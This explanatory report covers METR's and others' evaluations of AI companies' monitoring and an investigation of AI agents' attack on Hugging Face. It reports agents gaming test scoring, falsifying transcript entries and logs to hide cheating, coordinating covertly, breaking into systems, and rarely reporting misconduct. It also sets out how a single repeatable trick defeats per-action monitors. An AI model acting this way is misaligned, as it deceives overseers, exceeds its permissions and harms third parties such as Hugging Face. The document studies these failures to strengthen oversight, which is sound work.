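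But the written reasoning must also be honest and readable, and the evidence for that was thinner. The companies told METR that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible, but this would not reveal accidents such as Anthropic's mistaken scoring of written reasoning. The reasoning may also not stay readable. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told a Senate hearing in September that the year before, researchers had seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English and could not fully understand it.

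Rein thought Anthropic's monitoring would often miss a single rogue action but would catch a misaligned Claude within days, or weeks at most. An agent has to take many actions to achieve anything substantial, so even a poor monitor will probably catch it. For example, suppose a monitor catches only 5% of harmful actions. An agent would have a 95% chance of getting away with one, a 36% chance of getting away with 20 (0.95²⁰), and a 0.6% chance of getting away with 100 (0.95¹⁰⁰).

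The calculation fails if the agent has a trick that works every time, because repeating it doesn't raise the chance of being caught. Rein found at least one weakness of this kind. The models of early 2026 were very bad at exploiting it, even with Rein's help, which is reassuring about those models but not about the monitor.

### What METR added to the companies' own reports

Twenty of the 44 incidents came from METR's tests or from companies that shared them privately, so the public would probably not have learned of them without the assessment. METR also assessed four competitors on the same questions, which no company could have done, and tested unreleased models. Rein's exercise produced a different kind of evidence from a company's description of its monitors, because Rein was trying to beat the monitors.

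Eleven days before the Frontier Risk Report came out, METR (2026) also published a review of a section of Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR wrote that the section did not adequately support this conclusion.

Ajeya Cotra, who led the Frontier Risk Report with Hjalmar Wijk, has since argued in a personal capacity that it is more urgent for investigators to produce new evidence than to check companies' safety claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says these claims are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that competitors could copy methods that work and scientists with no stake in the industry could judge the evidence and the investigators for themselves.

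The Frontier Risk Report partly meets this standard. METR published its incident database with transcripts from its own tests, which lets readers challenge its ratings, but they have no similar way to challenge much of what the companies told METR about their monitoring.

### What METR could not check

METR had to rely on the companies for most of what it knew about their internal use of agents. It attacked the monitors of only one company, Anthropic, so its general findings about monitoring combine that hands-on test with what the other three companies chose to describe. The flaws in Anthropic's monitoring became public because the company let METR look for them.

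The contracts also limited what readers could learn. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that companies removed a number of interesting details without any note in the text. It avoided inviting comparisons between companies and left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main judgment. Because companies could withdraw silently, readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started the process and dropped out.

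METR disclosed all this itself, which counts in its favour, and it stands by its conclusions. A reader commented under METR's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That fairly describes the bargaining position, although METR's criticism of Anthropic that same month suggests the relationship could survive some unfavourable findings.

A company also cannot share what it does not know, and no contract could have solved that problem. In January, a month before METR's assessment began, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried out a break-in that Anthropic did not find until August. METR had asked Anthropic about this kind of behaviour, but nobody at the company had read the records that showed it.

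### Whether the warnings changed anything before July

Anthropic made the clearest response. It fixed the flaws as Rein found them, in one case within a day, according to 80,000 Hours. But fixing them did not lead Anthropic to discover the break-ins it had already missed.

There is little sign of a change at OpenAI. METR had just written that routine monitoring, if companies applied it, would catch every incident METR knew of. Yet OpenAI left the agents' message board open after a team noticed it in late May, and ran the July hacking tests without chain-of-thought monitoring.

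Seven weeks is a short time to extend monitoring across a large company, and METR's private report to OpenAI may have been more pointed than the public one. But the public report made it easy for the companies to do nothing, because METR avoided comparing them and so none had to explain publicly why its own monitoring had gaps. They also had no legal duty to respond. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a commentary on the report, points out that no federal framework requires companies to accept independent assessment of these risks.

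METR's main judgment held up fairly well in July. The agents did not withstand a determined effort to stop them, but OpenAI made no such effort for weeks, and the agents needed less than 13 hours to do serious damage at Hugging Face. METR had asked how long a rogue deployment could last, but how much it could do before anyone responded turned out to matter more.

METR had also expected agents to become harder to contain within months, and they were at least trying harder to hide what they had done. According to Liu, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified at the September hearing that the July agents had spent days trying to conceal their cheating, including by interfering with logs.

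In May, METR hoped to repeat Rein's exercise at other companies. In October, it announced that a pilot test of OpenAI's internal monitoring had found several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

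## The METR and Redwood investigation at OpenAI

In the spring of 2026, METR assessed what agents might do inside an AI company. On 29 July, it agreed with OpenAI to investigate agents' recent attack on Hugging Face. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out that no law required OpenAI to publish so much about the attack. OpenAI also allowed the outside investigation voluntarily. The investigators produced an unusually detailed account of how the agents behaved, but they could answer only the questions that OpenAI had agreed to.

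### The terms

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, instead of the two days they had planned. They took no payment, but METR estimates they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the evidence.

The agreement contained seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the hacking test contributed. The first six resemble questions that METR had proposed the day before for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which is a fair question. METR answered yes, because so many of the test's tasks are impossible. But that answer puts some of the blame on the people outside OpenAI who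 designed the test, while the agreement did not cover what OpenAI's own training had contributed.

OpenAI also chose the dates, which ran from 26 June, when agents first gained administrator rights over the package service, to 13 July, when Hugging Face shut them out. Nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. They saw only one transcript (the record of a single agent's actions and written reasoning) from before OpenAI rebuilt the service on 6 July.

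METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI sent comments or redactions four times in August, and some comments were about emphasis and tone. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model behind most of the attack.

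METR states on the first page that, apart from redactions it mentions, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. This gives readers some protection, because METR could have used the statement to warn them that something important was missing. METR had no similar chance to comment on OpenAI's technical report, because it did not see that report before both reports came out on 26 August, although OpenAI had drawn on METR's findings.

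The investigators could not run the research model. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it. Disabling a dangerous model is sensible, but it meant that nobody could test how this one would behave under other conditions.

### What was out of scope

The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had got into computer systems, and how OpenAI had investigated the incident and planned to prevent another. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

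The investigators therefore had no mandate to ask why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June, or who approved the restart on 7 July. These decisions were the most likely to embarrass OpenAI or expose it to legal claims. METR could establish in great detail that the agents had misbehaved, but it could not determine whether the company had been careless.

Six days after the investigation's end date, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, so the investigation did not cover this serious episode. According to Platformer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that, on the public evidence, agents could have set up lasting hidden copies of themselves inside OpenAI after 12 July, though he doubted that they had. OpenAI says that it removed the known footholds and began a full rebuild of the cluster, and that the security company CrowdStrike helped validate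 its key findings. This makes Patel's scenario less likely, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI, and METR could not check under the terms of its agreement.

There is a reasonable case for starting with a narrow investigation. OpenAI was still working out what had happened, and METR had said that a limited inquiry could establish basic facts sooner than a full one. The report came out five weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role, while governments and other companies were still deciding how to respond. But a narrow investigation is a poor substitute for a full one if none follows.

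### How complete the evidence was

The investigators had two main sources. One was a copy of the agents' main message board, from which they reassembled about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The investigators had much less to work with on the first visit, when OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

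OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and identified a likely author for six more.

Comparing the transcripts with a separate record was the strongest part of their method, because it showed both sides how much was missing. A company that chooses which evidence a reviewer sees can mislead the reviewer, even by accident, without altering any of it. OpenAI deserves credit for supplying the missing material, since METR had been willing to publish with a warning about the gap. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified some of their records, so a report published before then would have lacked one of its most important findings.

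METR's records were incomplete because the agents' sandboxes sometimes reset and wiped recent activity, and some transcripts broke off early. METR estimates that it had records of a little over 90% of what agents did on the board in the week it studied. Agents also communicated in other places, though much less. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, the day after agents gained administrator rights on the machines that hosted it. METR thinks the agents are unlikely to have changed any messages, but it had no transcripts from that day and could not rule this out.

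The false entries in about 7% of the transcripts, where an agent made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another, are harder to assess. METR found only small, obvious tests, but more skilful forgeries would be harder to spot. The 7% is a minimum, because METR's search missed at least one simple case that the investigators knew about. METR argues that if agents had gone on to large-scale forgery, some half-successful attempts would probably have turned up. This inference is sensible, but it relies on the same partly falsified records.

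### Using a model that had taken part

The investigators could not read the transcripts themselves because many contained millions of tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes. A transcript of three million tokens in English would be roughly 2.25 million words long, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours to finish it. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take 195,000 hours, or almost a century of full-time work.

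The investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. To make this possible, OpenAI raised their usage limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute. Sol was also the public model that had played a small part in the attack.

Sol made some ordinary mistakes. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol's leniency toward misconduct was more troubling. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-sounding description. The Sol agent that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second Sol agent to check, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the action.

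METR did not catch Sol lying, but wrote that "we are not confident we would have detected it if it occurred". A person can check a claim that an agent sent a certain message by looking up the message. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is much harder to check, because it depends on Sol not having missed or excused the exceptions. METR also warns that Sol may have made the agents seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

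A model from another company might have been less inclined to side with the agents, but to use one, OpenAI would have had to expose confidential records to a competitor's system. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own machines would have kept the records private. Hugging Face had used one to analyse the attack in July. However, such models are weaker, and these transcripts were difficult even for Sol.

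### What the investigators added

METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. This contradicts OpenAI's technical report, which still described the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Platformer acknowledged that it had been repeating the same wrong explanation since July. According to METR, the agents had needed only four hours to work out how to produce the correct answer to any task. Guarding the answers more closely would therefore not have stopped them.

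The investigators also showed how organised the agents were. One agent with a large computing budget took over the work of the agent that had started the board. It sent out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Some agents acted as recruiters and persuaded others, often ones with little budget left, to try experiments that could ruin their own tasks but would give the group information. METR believes that the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have. A monitor that judges each agent separately might not detect that a strange experiment was part of a group project.

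Almost none of the agents considered telling a person about the cheating or hacking. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered it, and none of those agents told anyone. Some reasoned that reporting was not their job, while others saw no way to report and did not look for one. Giving agents an obvious way to report problems would take little effort, but these findings suggest that few would have used it without training.

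METR also found that the attack had weakened before Hugging Face ended it. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that Sol had identified as the main coordinators. METR thinks an outside process probably ended their runs, but could not identify it. Hugging Face's defenders therefore shut out a much smaller group on 13 July than the one that had broken in, which may have made their job easier.

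The two reports appear to conflict on falsified records. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". METR found false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had given it. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different record, or if OpenAI had not noticed the cases METR found. METR could not resolve this because it had not seen OpenAI's report and its agreement did not cover checking OpenAI's claims. Resolving it would help outsiders judge OpenAI's repairs, which rely heavily on monitors that read what agents do.

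Common Dreams misread the report in *'Urgency Is Real'*, which said that the agents had tried to hide their behaviour from OpenAI's human workers. METR found that agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but very rarely about deceiving people. This difference is evidence about the agents' motives, but it is less reassuring in practice, because a false entry meant for an automated scorer also misleads a person who reads the same transcript.

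### METR's standard for a full investigation

On 28 July, METR had asked AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents and to let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the access a thorough investigation would require, and the investigators at OpenAI received only part of it.

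| What METR proposed | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the research model that did most of the damage |
| Complete transcripts, or the test environments | Nearly complete transcripts for one week, supplied on the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers, within the seven questions |
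| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, because causes in training were out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

Being able to run the model may be the most valuable item on the list. A transcript shows only one run, and an agent might act differently on another, as Anthropic found when it reran its own models after their break-ins. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the few agents that refused to attack Hugging Face would refuse again.

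Searches of the training data would show how often a model had done similar things before and whether it had been rewarded for them. METR also suggested ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes. These tests can separate a cause from a coincidence, but retraining a large model is expensive. OpenAI searched its training records and reported that cheating had increased during training. This report is more believable because it is unflattering to the company, but OpenAI chose which training runs to describe.

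### The comparison with air-crash investigators

The investigators' judgment was independent, but their access depended on OpenAI, which could redact the report and decide whether to invite METR again. Some readers therefore refused to call the investigation independent at all. This goes too far, because METR published findings that contradicted OpenAI's account of the agents' motives and openly stated its own doubts about the evidence.

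Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI offered a more useful version of the criticism in a Guardian article quoted by Common Dreams. They wrote that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They proposed a federal body for serious AI incidents, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air crashes.

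The NTSB can investigate without an airline's permission. It can question employees, hire outside experts, and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over evidence or testify. Aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records. In the OpenAI case, an investigator with these powers could have questioned the on-call staff about 27 June, obtained the emails in which two employees had warned executives, and demanded the records from 19 July. OpenAI could not have limited the investigator to seven questions or one week of transcripts.

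Even so, the NTSB cannot fine an airline or order it to change anything. It publishes its findings and recommendations, and a separate regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, decides whether to impose new rules. An AI investigator built on this model could compel companies to provide evidence, which would remove METR's main limitation, but it would still need a regulator to require companies to fix the problems it found.

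METR raised the main argument for gentler terms in its own report, which is that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. METR says this concern affected its decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. The concern is realistic, because OpenAI could have refused the investigation and published only its own account. The public would then have been told the wrong motive and would not have learned about the falsified transcripts METR found. The report did not deter every company, since METR carried out an inquiry at Anthropic in September.

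The argument supports METR's caution under a voluntary system, but it is also a strong reason to change the system. If investigators soften a report to keep companies cooperating, readers cannot tell how much they softened it. Investigators would not depend on an invitation if companies could not refuse an investigation. METR would still have a role, because Arnold and Llerena want the new body to work with outside experts like it.

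METR found OpenAI's researchers forthcoming, but employees who expect a subpoena may say as little as they legally can. Aviation law reduces this problem by keeping the NTSB's conclusions about an accident out of lawsuits for damages. Arnold and Llerena suggest similar limits. Investigations would open only after clearly defined events and cover only the incident, the law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would lead so that a company did not face several investigations at once.

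Knowing when to start an investigation is a harder problem. An air crash is visible to everyone, but OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only after Hugging Face had made it public. An investigator with all the NTSB's powers would have had no reason to visit Anthropic after its undetected break-in in January, and a duty to report incidents would not have helped.

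## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic discovered its January break-in only in August, while staff were gathering transcripts for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An investigator who starts only after an incident is known would have had no reason to ask for those records. An evaluator embedded in the company can read its records and watch its systems before anyone suspects a problem. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to have outside evaluators on site, though OpenAI gave them much less freedom.

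### From testing finished models to a standing presence

Outside testers used to see a model mainly just before its release. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside groups received early versions of a model, sometimes with fewer safeguards or with its raw chain of thought, and tested it for abilities such as hacking and tendencies such as deception. OpenAI had to review and approve anything they wanted to publish. Its sample contract terms made both the output of unreleased models and the contract itself confidential, so a tester who signed could not tell readers what it had agreed to.

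Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The main model involved was never meant for release, so it might never have had a pre-release test. Apollo also pointed out that models can recognise when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test hard to interpret. An evaluator who can read the records of a model's ordinary work has a better chance of seeing how it behaves when it does not think it is being tested.

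In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow down how fast they improve their models, partly because AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer. Amodei proposed that every leading company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training and its finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for the others. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported the promise on 12 September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge for OpenAI that day.

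Amodei described embedded evaluators as the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. Anthropic's conditional promises to delay development depend on facts about its competitors that it expects it will often lack. Embedded evaluators could provide those facts. If METR had staff in two rival companies and each promised to pause as long as the other did, METR could tell each company whether the other was keeping its promise without revealing trade secrets.

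The two companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains a weaker pledge to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A company could meet that pledge with a short contract on a narrow question. In November, OpenAI presented its new agreements as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has plausibly met the Accord but has not kept Altman's pledge (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

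METR was working at Anthropic before any of these promises. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) dates the start of METR's study of AI-assisted research there to 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay. METR carried out a separate inquiry there in September. The October announcement therefore strengthened an existing relationship.

### What each company agreed to

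Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. METR may publish its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them, but Anthropic can make METR remove material in predefined categories of sensitive information. Anthropic decides what falls into those categories.

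Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see this material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with several other organisations.

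OpenAI announced agreements with four groups on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is investigating whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions. It will examine four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims are specific enough to be disproved. For example, a single attempt in OpenAI's records would disprove the third, although no search could fully prove it.

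METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run. It has also agreed in principle to test OpenAI's monitors again. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will judge how well OpenAI's internal tests measure deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

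The fourth group, Goodfire, specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire wants to stay independent, but helping OpenAI fix its models is still a different job from telling the public about their problems.

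The most detailed published terms concern METR's team at Anthropic and two of the teams at OpenAI.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and length | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, six weeks from early December |
| Equipment and access | Company equipment, workspace and internal tools, similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training records and monitoring data, with tools and computing power for tests | OpenAI devices, temporary workspace, a handful of models and selected internal tests |
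| Scope | Assessing the risks of Anthropic's models | Whether models subvert oversight, and whether OpenAI would notice | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports | Transluce controls its report but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Predefined categories, which Anthropic interprets | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

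OpenAI's version gives evaluators far less access than employees have. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets anything beyond the initial material, but Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

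METR's narrow scope at OpenAI also makes it less useful for verifying a pause. METR can study one training run in depth, but that would not show Anthropic whether OpenAI had stopped its other runs.

The clause on internal-only models is the most damaging restriction. Transluce will examine at least one such model but cannot publish anything about it. If the same clause had applied to METR's investigation in August, the public report would have had to leave out the research model behind most of the July attack and cover only the small minority that ran on a public model. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in hiding the abilities of future products, but the main reason to put evaluators inside a company is to examine systems that outsiders cannot access.

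OpenAI's rule on conversations with staff could also suppress important findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) states that the team can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which OpenAI's 2025 sample contract terms would have forbidden. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule has some justification, because engineers can be mistaken and staff may talk more freely if nobody will quote them. However, some facts exist only in people's memories. If an engineer told Apollo why a team had ignored an alert, and there was no written record, OpenAI could decline to confirm the account. Apollo could then tell readers only that OpenAI had declined.

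Payment is less of a problem. OpenAI has generally offered to pay outside testers, but no payment depends on the results. Transluce is taking no money for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies the devices. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its study of AI-assisted research but used free tokens, mostly to analyse data.

OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication, which makes sense for a short time if an evaluator has found a flaw in a monitor that OpenAI still has to fix. But a long delay could keep a finding from the public until after OpenAI has released the model or started training its successor.

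OpenAI's evaluators work on contracts that expire, so the company can end their access without dismissing them. Transluce's pilot should finish in mid-January, and the two sides intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027, on terms they have yet to settle. Transluce will therefore be writing its report on OpenAI while it hopes for broader access from the company. As a safeguard, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which sits above the company's executives, and can also take disputes to the committee.

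### What METR has reported from Anthropic

On 20 October, METR published its first review since the October announcement, but it had agreed to the review under older terms. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal Risk Report of August and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low, as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

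The reviewers also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Although their access was limited, they saw examples in the internal report that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A safety argument that relies on weak capabilities holds only while they stay weak. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, examined how quickly capabilities were growing. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the study, holding about 15 interviews and analysing internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

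Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that they were very uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9.

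When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier scores, or that competitors may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks. If Anthropic's older models were better than their scores, some of the apparent acceleration did not happen, and the main figure is less alarming.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old rate (1 + 0.2 × 1). Such a doubling can meet the research threshold in Anthropic's safety framework, and Anthropic declared the threshold met five days later. Anthropic gave its own reasons, and the timing does not prove that METR's study influenced it, but it would have been awkward for Anthropic to deny that week that it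 had reached the threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

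The public sentence was defensible as Anthropic's best estimate. But "not yet" suggests a safe margin below the threshold of two, while an estimate of 1.97 with wide uncertainty means the true value was almost as likely to be above the threshold as below it. Only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the difference, and Anthropic deserves credit for showing METR the private one.

The public still cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better reason than avoiding embarrassment, since a detailed account of how to double the pace of AI research would help rivals do the same and could make the race more dangerous. But almost any good evidence about the pace of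 AI research would also be useful to a competitor.

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what is missing. But some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove. METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Readers have more reason to want to see evidence that experts find ambiguous than evidence for a clear result, where they can reasonably take an expert's word.

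In this case, Anthropic could redact "any non-public information", which seems much broader than the predefined categories it had announced three weeks earlier. The study had started in August, so an older contract may have governed it, and the new terms may still be untested in practice. If the new terms did apply, the predefined categories must be very wide.

### The comparison with bank examiners

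Anthropic has compared METR's team to resident bank examiners, who work full-time inside the banks they oversee. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, stations examiners at the largest ones. Like METR's team, these examiners see a company's daily work instead of its occasional reports, but their legal position is very different.

| | OCC examiners at a large US bank | METR at Anthropic |
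|---|---|---|
| Entry | The law obliges the bank to admit them | Anthropic invited METR |
| Information | All the bank's affairs; they can question officers under oath | Access similar to Anthropic's risk assessors, and voluntary interviews |
| Orders | The OCC can order a bank to stop unsafe practices | None |
| Penalties | The OCC can fine a bank, remove its executives and, in extreme cases, close it | None |
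| Publication | Examination findings are confidential | METR publishes, subject to redactions |
| Funding | Compulsory fees from the banks | Donations, plus free use of AI models |

METR's one advantage over the OCC's bank examiners is its right to publish. Secrecy does less harm in banking because the OCC can act on what its examiners find. METR can only tell people what it finds, so each redaction weakens its only form of pressure. Anthropic's terms would be less troubling if METR could also give the unredacted evidence to an authority with the power to intervene.

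The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) is funded by fees from the banks it supervises. Banks cannot withhold the fees when they dislike a finding, so the OCC does not depend on any one bank's goodwill. A similar compulsory fee on AI companies could pay for evaluators who now rely on donors and free tokens.

Supervisors with legal powers may not use them well. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors at the Federal Reserve had 31 open findings against it. They had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them in time. Giving METR's team the OCC's powers would therefore solve only part of the problem. But the Federal Reserve had the power to act, and others could later ask why it had not.

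Anthropic seems to accept that invitations are not enough in the long run. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could back such evaluators, including who pays them, what they may see and how they stay independent. A law requiring companies to admit evaluators would change the first row of the table, but changing the rows on orders and penalties would also require a regulator.

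### Objections to relying on METR

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) flatly concludes that it is not. The essay appeared in September, before Anthropic published its terms, but most of its objections still apply. Gyges considers METR's lack of independence the most serious. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would have to step aside.

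The financial ties are less direct. Gyges points out that the free tokens METR accepts are the AI companies' main product and worth a great deal of money. METR also recently received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main donors are investors in Anthropic, had funded that programme. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving's money was meant for METR from the start, but admits to having no proof.

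METR's October review is evidence against the strongest version of this objection. METR called Anthropic's case far from adequate even though Anthropic could have vetoed the review, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. But friendship may still have some effect. METR had admitted in May that its need for good relations with companies affected some of its decisions. An evaluator with no friends at the company might have pushed harder, though it might also have received less information.

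Such conflicts are hard to avoid in a young field where few people have the necessary skills and many of them have worked together. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate, and OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Neither measure deals with friendships. Gyges proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. The review would cost METR little compared with the credibility it could gain, and METR would not need a company's permission to do it.

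Gyges doubts that METR has enough staff to record what Anthropic is doing, let alone check it. Six of METR's roughly 35 employees, about 17%, are working inside Anthropic, which employs thousands of people. METR now has work to do at OpenAI as well.

Auditors read only a sample of the records, which works well for finding common problems. If 1% of an agent's runs involve misconduct, an evaluator who reads 300 random runs has a 95% chance of finding at least one case (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But Anthropic's July search found only six harmful runs among 141,006, and at that rate a random sample of 300 would have had about a 1.3% chance of including one. A team of six evaluators can therefore tell whether a company's routine practices are careless, but they need AI to search the records for rare but serious incidents.

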